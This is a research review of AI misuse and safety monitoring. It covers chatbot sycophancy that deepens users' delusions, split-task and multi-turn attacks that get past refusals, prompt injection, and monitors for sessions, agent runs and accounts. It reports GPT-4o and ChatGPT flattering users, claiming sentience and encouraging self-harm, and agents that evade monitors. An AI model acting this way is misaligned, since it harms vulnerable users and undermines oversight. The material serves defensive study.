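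Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that the problem is less distillation itself than how the companies got access. American companies also distil each other's models. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil one another. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, described the February accusations as part of a long-running debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard practice.

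LawAI, a legal research institute, calls distillation common practice but says some Chinese developers appear to go well beyond it. The US government has sided with Anthropic on the larger campaigns. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of a systematic effort to copy American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026).

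Using fraudulent accounts or stolen payment cards is wrong whatever the copier learns, and so is sending customers' private data to another company without telling them. But these wrongs aren't evidence that the resulting model is dangerous. The danger depends on whether copying gives the model a dangerous ability earlier than its developers would have managed alone, and on what safeguards they add. Even the general benefit of copying is uncertain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the likely impact of the February campaigns "very mixed", and most distillation fairly benign.

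Zhipu's campaign is the strongest support for the safety argument because the company deliberately sought hacking skills. Its researchers turned public data about software vulnerabilities into practice puzzles, collected solutions from another American company's model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. They had first tried Anthropic's more capable Fable model, but gave up after its cybersecurity safeguards made the answers less useful. According to Anthropic, the researchers chose the other two models specifically because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

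## Harm that builds up over a long conversation

A long conversation can cause harm that nobody intends, unlike the cases so far, in which somebody wanted the harmful result. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025), who analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that they run to more than a million words.

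Few filters would block a reply that calls an idea promising and offers to explore it. But hundreds of such replies can strengthen a delusion, make someone dependent on the chatbot, or turn a vague wish into a dangerous plan.

### How agreement feeds on itself

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If u stands for the user's messages and r for the model's replies, then

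r_t depends on u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, u_t

and the user's next message depends partly on r_t. A user might begin by wondering whether a pattern in some numbers means anything. The model agrees that it might and adds a few reasons. The user comes back with a bolder claim, and the model now has a conversation to continue in which it has already agreed. Models also have a general tendency towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them, partly because developers train them on human ratings and people like being agreed with.

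Each time the model agrees, it can feel to the user like fresh confirmation. A user who gives an idea a 5% chance of being true, and treats each agreement as mild evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.3, will be 91% sure after 20 agreements. But if the model would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its replies are not evidence, and the probability should still be 5%.

Anthropic found this loop in real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. Users typically sought validation, received it and built on it. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

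By contrast, when users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions, the conversations mostly stayed at the same level of severity. Someone might repeatedly ask what to text a partner, with no request more worrying than the last. A monitor that looks only for escalation would miss this dependence.

These findings are rough because a language model judged the escalation from summaries of 132 groups of conversations, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the summaries weren't always faithful. The study also mainly measured the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because people don't always report back to the chatbot.

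User ratings don't correct the problem. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, often because they regretted it. A company that trained directly on such ratings could strengthen the loop, although a preference model (a model that scores replies during training) that Anthropic tested had only a weak effect in either direction.

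### Logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

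The chatbot often handled crises badly. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. After the 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence only 17% of the time. (The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and a third elsewhere.)

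Many warning signs were visible without reading the whole conversation. The model that labelled the logs was given each message with only the three before it. Two researchers checked its most sensitive labels and confirmed 85% of the messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 62% of those flagged for violent thoughts. Adler likewise reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

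A message-level filter therefore has some evidence here, unlike in a hacking task that has been split up well, but that evidence is hard to act on. Telling someone that an idea could be important is usually harmless, so blocking every such reply would make the chatbot useless for encouragement. Two hundred such replies in a month are much stronger evidence of a problem, but a system has to count them to detect it.

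### Whether the conversation causes the decline

People who are already in distress may talk longer, so none of this proves that long conversations harm people. Imagine 1,000 users, 20 of them in distress, and a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. If half the distressed users and 5% of the others have very long conversations, 17% of the users with very long conversations will be in distress, compared with 1% of everyone else.

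This problem especially affects the chat-log study because the researchers recruited people who had reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who talked just as much and were fine. Anthropic's study covers ordinary users but examines each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over time. It found that, among conversations users rated, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but it can't show whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

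An experimenter can, however, change the length of a conversation and measure the effect on the model. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and replayed them to newer models. Each model wrote the next reply after every user message. In the main test, the model received at most 20 messages. In another, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation.

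The share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. Every 100 extra messages also raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of replies that cultivated a relationship by about 6, even after adjusting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Sycophancy didn't clearly change.

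This is better evidence of cause than the logs, because the model's reply can't influence how distressed the user was beforehand. But samples from near the start of a conversation don't have 350 earlier messages to add, so they drop out of the longer condition and apparently stay in the baseline. Part of the increase may therefore reflect a difference between long and short conversations. The experiment also can't show whether a worse reply would have made anyone more deluded, because the users' messages were fixed.

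Newer models did better, though not consistently. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o when it answered the same messages again. The rate in the original transcripts was 86.2%, but that is a less fair baseline because the researchers had picked those transcripts for their bad replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64.1%, higher than that of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

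### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that by October the company had retrained its default model and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 the company described further training to recognise warning signs that emerge gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

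A rate of 95% can't rise by 50%, so the second test must have been different and probably harder. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean going from 20% safe to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. Both tests are internal and measure whether the model replied as OpenAI intended, not whether users fared better.

The May update also lets ChatGPT's safeguards use information from earlier conversations. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use if a serious concern comes up in a later chat, for example when someone who has mentioned suicide asks an ordinary-sounding question about medicines. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about someone's mental state could affect unrelated conversations.

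### Deliberate escalation and a monitor trained to stop it

People with harmful aims can also benefit from a long conversation. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, define harm amplification as help that lets malicious users do more than they could alone, either by supplying expertise they lack or by letting them work on a larger scale. Their benchmark, HarmAmp, has 432 malicious scenarios in 12 categories of risk and 446 harmless ones that can look suspicious. Each malicious scenario had to meet three conditions:

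- The model's help has to add something that a web search wouldn't.
- The result has to be usable, such as working code or a plan aimed at a particular target, rather than general information.
- The task has to need at least three distinct stages.

In 64% of the scenarios, the user mainly lacks knowledge. In 23%, the model turns scattered details about a target into something the user can act on, and in 13%, it adapts a working scheme to more targets or channels. Another language model played the user, following a plan of about four steps and adjusting each message to the previous reply. All the steps happened in one conversation, so the model had access to all of them, unlike in the split tasks that researchers sent to fresh sessions.

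Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply in 9.9% of the 132 test scenarios when the user stated the whole goal in one message, and in 86.4% when the conversation took several turns. The rate rose from 0.8% to 42.4% for Qwen3-4B and from zero to 14.4% for GPT-5-mini.

Part of the increase comes from having more chances to fail. If each of Llama's replies had an independent 9.9% chance of being harmful, about 35% of four-step conversations would contain at least one harmful reply. Most of the increase remains unexplained, but the two conditions also differ in how openly the user states the goal. Guo and colleagues chose the scenarios for amplification, but their score only counts conversations with a harmful reply and doesn't measure uplift.

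TrajSafe is a small language model that monitors a conversation by reading it before each of the assistant's replies. By default it does nothing, but it can privately instruct the assistant to add a caution, ask the user a question that might reveal intent, limit how specific the answer is, steer towards a safer goal, or refuse.

The researchers first trained TrajSafe on example conversations to teach it these options. They replaced many of the interventions in the examples with randomly chosen ones, because some kinds would otherwise have been too rare to learn. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the monitor practises on simulated conversations and earns a reward for good results. At each turn it tried two possible actions and followed both, so that the conversation branched like a tree and the training could compare how different interventions turned out. The reward was

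R = ½(1 − h) + ½s

where h is another model's score for how harmful the conversation was, from 0 to 1, and s depends on how often TrajSafe intervened. With a harmless user, s is 1 if it never intervenes and below 0.3 if it does. With a malicious user, s is 0 if it never intervenes, 1 if it does so once or twice, and 0.3 lower for each further intervention. For a malicious conversation with an h of 0.1, two interventions therefore earn 0.95, while five earn only 0.50.

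The table compares TrajSafe with gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's reasoning classifier. In this comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard checked only prompts, and when it flagged one, it added a warning to the assistant's instructions. Used this way, it reduced harm more than any other ready-made classifier in the study.

| Assistant | Measure | No monitor | gpt-oss-safeguard | TrajSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
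| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful conversations | 86.4% | 29.6% | 9.9% |
| | Needless refusals | 8.9% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful conversations | 42.4% | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| | Needless refusals | 21.2% | 62.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Harmful conversations | 14.4% | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| | Needless refusals | 12.3% | 53.4% | 15.1% |

TrajSafe added one to four refusals across the 146 harmless conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. These conversations came from questions chosen to look risky, so all the refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use. TrajSafe intervened on about 5% of turns with harmless users and 27% to 40% with malicious ones. With malicious users, it asked questions or redirected the conversation more often than it refused outright. It made each turn about a third slower, while gpt-oss-safeguard made each turn 90% slower.

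Both systems read the full conversation, so TrajSafe's advantage must come from what it does with the history. It had trained on scenarios from the same benchmark, which helped it, but it also did better on tasks adapted from a separate benchmark, AgentHarm. On those tasks, TrajSafe cut Llama's rate from 73% to 15%, while gpt-oss-safeguard cut it to 33%.

One of the paper's examples raises doubt about how much conversation history TrajSafe uses. A simulated parent who wants to secretly read a teenager's text messages alternates between requests that mention secrecy and requests that sound like ordinary parental controls. TrajSafe intervened on the two that mentioned secrecy and let the other three pass. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that it tracks intent. But at least one of the innocent-sounding requests came after the user had revealed the plan, so TrajSafe may have been reacting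 mostly to the latest message.

All the malicious users were simulated, and real ones would adapt to the monitor. The study also doesn't cover people in distress. TrajSafe's reward divides users into malicious and harmless, and someone developing a delusion is neither. A monitor would lose reward for interrupting a well-meaning user whose beliefs were becoming dangerous. Asking questions and changing the conversation's direction could work well for such users, but someone would first have to define a good outcome for them.

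### The objection that monitoring is intrusive

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor, and some may stop if they know that software is looking for signs of decline. The monitor will also misjudge many users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 1,200 people in every million users and wrongly flag almost 10,000. Even clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were acceptable.

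It is also unclear who should decide what counts as decline. Unusual religious beliefs and intense attachments aren't illnesses. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower them even when the intent is good, though they make an exception for acute crises, where immediate safety comes first.

How serious the objection is depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If the model only becomes more careful, a false alarm does little harm, and the model was processing the conversation anyway. Keeping notes for later conversations is more intrusive, which is presumably why OpenAI limits its summaries to serious risks and deletes them after a time. Human review is more intrusive still. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that one former reviewer felt she read people's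 diaries for a living, and that the small team couldn't keep up.

OpenAI's policy in August 2025 followed roughly this order. Staff reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. That seems reasonable, because an unexpected police visit could itself harm someone in crisis. But it leaves the chatbot to handle much of the response in those cases. In their chat-log study, Moore and colleagues found that many participants went through repeated crises, which suggests that a hotline number isn't enough for everyone. Moore and colleagues propose letting trained crisis responders join flagged chats. That would be far more intrusive than an automatic change of tone, so it would be easier to justify if users had agreed to it in advance.

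## Monitors that read a whole session or agent run

An agent can send an email, pay a bill or delete a file before anyone notices a problem. A monitor that follows the agent's whole session therefore has to recognise harm early enough to stop it. TrajSafe does something similar for chatbots by steering their replies. Monitors for agents more often stop the run or ask a human to review it.

### The parts of a trajectory monitor

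To the three choices that define a monitor (what it reads, when it scores and how), Pramod and colleagues add a threshold at which it acts. Suppose a monitor may see the whole trajectory so far, checks after every message from the agent, and rates the latest one from 1 (harmless) to 10 (clearly malicious). If the threshold is 7 and the first five scores are 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9, the monitor flags the run at its fourth check. In general, the first flag comes at message

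t* = min{t in C : σ_t ≥ θ}

where C is the set of messages at which the monitor checks, σ_t is the score at message t, and θ is the threshold.

A monitor that checks only users' messages can't flag a dangerous tool call. Checking more often gives a monitor more chances to catch harm, but also to make a mistake. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can delay the first flag. With a threshold of 9, the monitor in the example wouldn't flag anything until its fifth check.

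### Judging requests or judging actions

Monitors also differ in what they evaluate. A content-based monitor evaluates the words sent to the agent, for example by checking whether the user's requests together serve a malicious goal. An action-based monitor checks whether the agent's latest action is malicious and uses the rest of the record only as context.

Content-based and action-based monitors usually give similar results for split tasks, because the agent does what the user asks. Their results differ for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Suppose an agent is summarising someone's inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger. A content-based monitor will tend to raise the alarm even if the agent ignores the instruction, because the malicious words are still in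 the record. An action-based monitor should raise it only if the agent starts forwarding invoices.

Pramod and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on about 6,200 trajectories:

- 1,165 are multi-step tasks. Of these, 582 are harmful tasks that the user has split into harmless-looking requests within one session, and 583 are harmless.
- 582 are harder versions of the split tasks, with harmless requests mixed in.
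- 1,644 begin like the split tasks but end with the agent refusing.
- 2,828 contain an injected instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 and ignores in 947.

They compared 17 monitor set-ups. Fourteen used general language models with different prompts and views, and three used guard models.

### The harm window

Most earlier tests of monitors asked only whether a run was harmful. This benchmark also records when. Its harm window opens at E, the message in which the agent first commits to a harmful action, and closes at O_exec, the tool call that carries out the overall goal:

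W = [E, O_exec]

A first flag before the window is early, and one after it is late. The interval metric is the share of harmful runs in which the first flag lands inside the window. Ordinary recall doesn't distinguish between these cases, since

recall = early share + timely share + late share

One trajectory has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The user gets the agent to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords, and then to steal financial data.

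| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Says it will look up the staff login page | Early |
| 14 | Drafts an email that poses as the IT department | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email to staff | Timely (the window opens) |
| 51 | Logs in as an employee | Timely |
| 67 | Commits to sending out the financial data | Timely |
| 68 | Sends the data | Timely (the window closes) |
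| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

The metric gives full credit for a flag at message 67, after the agent has collected passwords and broken into an account, but none for a flag at message 14. It excludes message 14 because a draft harms nobody until someone sends it, and a monitor that interrupts every worrying draft would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work. A provider might still prefer the earlier flag, since stopping the run at that point would have prevented the password collection and the break-in.

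### What the monitors caught, and when

The table shows four of the set-ups, all using Gemma 4, an open model from Google, as the monitor. "In window" is the interval metric with the threshold that gave the best result while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs. A provider has to choose its threshold beforehand, so the table also shows results on split tasks when the researchers set the threshold using a separate sample of harmless runs.

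| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | In window | In window, threshold set beforehand | Injection: AUC | In window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest agent message only, judges the action | 0.904 | 33% | 33% | 0.921 | 62% |
| Full history, judges the requests | 0.960 | 17% | 4% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Full history, judges the latest action | 0.952 | 43% | 21% | 0.985 | 95% |
| Extracts quotes from the history, then judges those | 0.953 | 50% | 38% | 0.990 | 90% |

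Judging the requests separated harmful runs from harmless ones as well as judging the actions did on split tasks, but it was barely better than guessing on injected instructions. Every run in the injection test contains the malicious instruction, and the content-based monitor gave the maximum score to 63% of the runs in which the agent ignored it, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%.

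Another comparison used almost the same prompt wording but showed the monitor the agent's messages and asked about the agent's latest action. AUC on injected instructions rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma, and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6. The framing of the question evidently matters a great deal, although what the monitor saw also changed.

Every monitor had poor timing on split tasks, almost entirely because it flagged too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email. Two were on actions that were already harmful, so the label was probably late, and only one was plainly unjustified. The content-based monitor also tended to flag the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raised its share of timely flags from 17% to 41%. The low scores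 therefore partly reflect a strict definition of when harm begins.

Another weakness is that the monitors flag many runs in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done harm. With most of the models tested, the action-based monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, responding to the preparation that came before the refusal. The content-based monitor flagged 82% to 99% with nearly every model and typically gave the refusal itself a score of 8 or 9, apparently because a message that declines to help with fraud mentions fraud. Stopping the agent achieves nothing in these runs, but the flag could help someone reviewing the account, since the user did ask for something harmful.

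### Limits of simulated runs

Gemma wrote all the new agent messages and simulated the tool results. It also knew the harmful goal while completing the split tasks, which could have left clues for the monitors. When the researchers rewrote 50 runs without telling Gemma the goal, a monitor's AUC after eight messages hardly changed, going from 0.885 to 0.881. That check makes an obvious leak unlikely, but real tools return messier results, which may be harder to monitor than simulated ones.

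The labels are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5 marked where the harm began in the split tasks and found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful runs. GPT-5.6 Sol independently marked 40 of the runs and chose exactly the same message in 27 of them.

A 10% limit on false alarms is also lenient, because real misuse is probably so rare that nearly all flags at that rate would be wrong. At a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat had no usable threshold with Gemma, because too many harmless runs received top scores.

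Finally, the runs are fixed, so an attacker can't adapt to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues had a model reword the agent's explanations and the injected instructions to avoid detection, but this worked in at most 5 of 40 runs. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where the agent itself is the adversary and plans its actions to avoid detection. On that test, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 never caught 20 of the 40 attacks, even with ten tries at each, at a 1% false-positive rate.

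### Training guards on whole runs

Most of those monitors were general-purpose models given a prompt. Researchers have also trained guards specifically for agents, which differ in what they learn from.

*BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard on labels for whole runs. Its software searches research papers and security reports for new kinds of attack, turns them into tasks, and has an agent attempt them on a computer. Another component then labels each finished run safe or unsafe for the guard to train on. The guard's mistakes on runs held back from training guide the next round of tasks.

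On the AgentHazard benchmark, with GPT-5.5 running the agent, three guards trained this way averaged 82.38% accuracy, compared with 38.79% for seven ready-made guards. Much of that difference comes from the high share of harmful runs. The published scores imply that 195 of the 263 runs were harmful, so a guard that flagged every run would have scored 74%. They also imply that the new guards wrongly flagged 26 to 32 of the 68 harmless runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro running the agent, flagging every run would have scored about 93%, higher than any of the new guards.

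After training, the guards were clearly better at recognising harmful runs. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, Llama Guard's recall rose from 3.59% to 92.82%. But accuracy on such a lopsided test is weak evidence of how the guards would treat ordinary users.

### Training guards on single steps

A label for a whole run doesn't identify which action made the run unsafe. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model to check each tool call in context before it runs. Their training data contain sets of runs that are identical up to a risky step. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it notices the danger and finishes the task safely. Each set also includes a harmless task that uses the same tools, so that the guard can't just learn to treat a tool as unsafe.

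StepGuard cut the average success rate of injected-instruction attacks on working agents by 77.3% compared with no guard. The agents' success at legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points.

StepGuard judged 84.8% of single steps correctly on average across two benchmarks. It scored 95.7% on steps from AgentDojo, which tests injected instructions, but only 73.8% on steps from AgentHarm, where the user's own request is harmful. LlamaGuard3-8B, an ordinary content classifier, scored 82.2% on the AgentHarm steps, so classifying content still works well when the harm is visible in the text.

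Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, went further and trained a guard to choose the right moment. Before each action, StepSafe can let the agent continue, ask a clarifying question or stop the run. For each unsafe training run, a language model marked when the risk first became visible, which step broke the rules, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. The reward depends on the stage:

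| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the risk is visible | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no violation yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The violation, if harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Under this scheme, a clarifying question about the draft phishing email would probably earn the full reward, while a flag at that point counts as too early under the harm window. It makes sense to allow questions sooner because a question inconveniences an honest user much less than a blocked run does.

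StepSafe also learns from its false alarms. When it repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, it writes a rule explaining why such cases are harmless. Training uses the rule only if it clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the real violations it is tested against.

Gu and colleagues compared guards using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The two sizes of StepSafe scored 53.0 and 54.4 across five benchmarks, ahead of StepGuard at 46.2 but behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 66.6. StepSafe flagged 20% to 25% of safe runs. In the unsafe runs used to test timing, the smaller version intervened at the last preventable step or one step before it 59% of the time, earlier about 20% of the time, and too late or never 21% of the time.

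Two guards designed to assess whole runs, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, missed few violations in this comparison but flagged 59% and 65% of safe runs, respectively. A run counted as flagged if the guard intervened at any step, so these guards presumably had many chances to misjudge an unfinished run. The scoring rule also matters for other comparisons. AgentDoG's accuracy on the ATBench benchmark was 50% in this study and 62% in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

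### Reading internal activity

Guards may also detect more than their verdicts show. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) built pairs of runs with the same messages and final action. The runs differed only in that one lacked part of the description of the tool the agent used, which made the action unsafe. Three guards' verdicts ranked the unsafe run as more dangerous no more often than chance.

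The guards' internal activity did differ between safe and unsafe runs. The researchers could pick out the unsafe version in a pair up to 94% of the time by using the average difference between safe and unsafe runs in other pairs. When they removed part of the description of a tool that the agent never used, the signal almost disappeared, as it should. The pattern for unsafe tool use was almost unrelated to the pattern for openly harmful content, which helps explain why a guard trained on harmful text can fail at judging actions.

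Jiao and Anderson's system, TACIT, runs the finished transcript through a language model and applies a probe to that model's activations, so it doesn't need access to the agent's own internals. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each class, then averages the scores for the safe and unsafe classes. A plain probe scored 80.7 across six benchmarks, and a version that combines several layers of the model scored 86.2. The best ready-made guard scored 62.3.

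TACIT had trained on other runs from the same benchmarks, which gave it a large advantage. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the combined version scored 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the best ready-made guard. On the TraceSafe benchmark, its score fell from 86.5 to 48.3. Much of what it learned apparently applied only to the style or labelling rules of particular benchmarks. Its speed is a more dependable advantage, since it takes about 40 milliseconds per run and doesn't write out a verdict.

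### Unsafe runs in which nobody meant harm

An agent can also do serious damage through its own mistakes. An agent asked to reschedule a meeting might send private notes to the wrong person because it didn't check the recipient. A monitor that looks for malicious intent would miss this, because the user's request is honest and nobody has tampered with the tools.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, collected 596 runs of this kind, 430 of them unsafe, with an average length of 24 steps. They sort the mistakes by what the agent got wrong:

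- It went beyond what the user had authorised.
- It relied on a tool or permission it didn't have.
- It stated something without evidence.
- It skipped a necessary check.
- It lost track of what had already happened.

In one example, an agent looks up a hotel's address, the lookup fails, and the agent invents an address. The invented address looks ordinary, and only the failed lookup just before it shows that something is wrong.

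Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at recognising unsafe runs, with a macro-F1 of 80.3, compared with 91.0 for trained people. Finding the mistake was much harder. No model scored above 38 at placing it within three steps and naming its exact type, while people scored 73. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and GPT-5.5's score for recognising unsafe runs fell from 73.0 at its low reasoning setting to 68.8 at its high one.

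Wang and colleagues also cut off each unsafe run right after its first risky action, which is closer to what a live monitor would face. No model scored above 64.4. The published figures imply that Sonnet caught about 88% of the full unsafe runs but only 40% of the shortened ones. It also wrongly flagged fewer safe runs, 6.5% instead of 24%, so part of the drop in recall may come from Sonnet flagging runs less readily overall. The rest of the drop suggests that much of the useful evidence appears only after the first risky action, when it may be too late to act. The test did not include live agents, so it doesn't measure how often a warning would have prevented harm.

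### Why more history doesn't always help

Reading the history helped the monitors recognise split tasks but also made them react sooner. Pramod and colleagues set the threshold beforehand and averaged over 500 random samples of harmless runs. Gemma's first flag was timely in 33% of harmful runs when it read only the agent's latest message, and in 26% when it judged the same action with the full history. With Qwen3.6, in a single sample, the full history did slightly better. But the monitor that read one message at a time missed many more harmful runs entirely.

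The likely reason is that early steps are ambiguous. A draft email from an IT department, a new email account and a search for staff addresses fit both a phishing attack and ordinary office work. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and each of these steps is independently five times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. A run with all three has only an 11% chance of being harmful, so a monitor that acts at that point will be wrong about eight times out of nine. Waiting for the agent to send the email would give the monitor much better evidence.

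Long records can also dilute evidence, as long prompts did for the Gemini probe that averaged its scores. A language model can overlook one important line among many irrelevant ones, even though it doesn't average its input. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Arike and colleagues, which found that monitors often do better with less information.

The quote-extracting monitor in the results table follows a design from that study. One call to a language model picks out at least five suspicious passages from the history, and a second call judges them without seeing the rest, so its judgement depends on which passages the first call picked. This monitor had the best timing on split tasks with Gemma. With Qwen3.6, it was worse at separating harmful runs from harmless ones than a monitor that read everything (AUC of 0.919 versus 0.962).

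The benchmark gives only weak evidence of dilution. Mixing harmless requests into the split tasks lengthened the harmful runs from about 30 messages to 42, and recall fell by one to five percentage points. But recall also fell for the monitor that reads one message at a time, which extra history can't affect. The runs may be too short to show the problem clearly.

Selecting and connecting evidence may matter more than reading all of it. Pramod and colleagues describe work by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), in which an agent spread a hidden task across several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that only received more history missed it. The monitor that caught it kept a running record of suspicious developments and checked how each new change connected to them.

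## Monitors that follow accounts and link activity between them

A session monitor can't connect the parts of a harmful task if the user asks for each one in a new conversation. A provider can connect them by keeping evidence about the whole account. If the parts come from different accounts, the provider first has to work out which requests belong together, which is much harder.

### A test for account-level monitors

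In 2025, Brown and colleagues created *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, a method of building test questions for monitors that remember what a user has asked. A weak model without safeguards had to get each question wrong, because otherwise a misuser would have no reason to consult a stronger model. A well-guarded model also had to refuse the question, because otherwise the misuser could ask that model directly.

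The researchers started with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones. Three capable models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of these, and Claude models refused 1,227 of those. A final filter for difficulty left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The researchers treated the agreed answers as correct, so a few may be wrong.

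A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then took the role of the misuser on the biology questions. It split each question into harmless-looking ones, sent them to a strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer. The table compares this approach with asking directly and with the best of four jailbreak methods.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
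| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had its biggest advantage over jailbreaks against GPT-5, the model that refused most consistently. GPT-5 answered about 48% of the smaller questions, which was enough to get half of the original questions right.

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the benefit to a misuser, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Guessing at random among four options would score 25%, so the gain from GPT-5 is closer to 25 percentage points than to 49.

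### Keeping the most suspicious queries

Individual messages contained little evidence of an attack for filters to detect. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 at distinguishing parts of refused questions from parts of ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer freely. For jailbreak prompts, its AUC was 0.71. Further training on examples of these same attacks raised the two figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

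The simplest way to add memory is to have a classifier read the account's latest queries. But a classifier can only take in so much text (fewer than 100 queries in this study), so old evidence disappears as the user sends more. Brown and colleagues instead kept a buffer of the 30 most suspicious queries from the account's entire history:

1. The retrained Llama Guard scores each new query.
2. If the score is among the account's 30 highest, the query goes into the buffer and pushes out the one with the lowest score.
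3. A language model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious query, and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If the answer is yes, the provider refuses that user's later requests.

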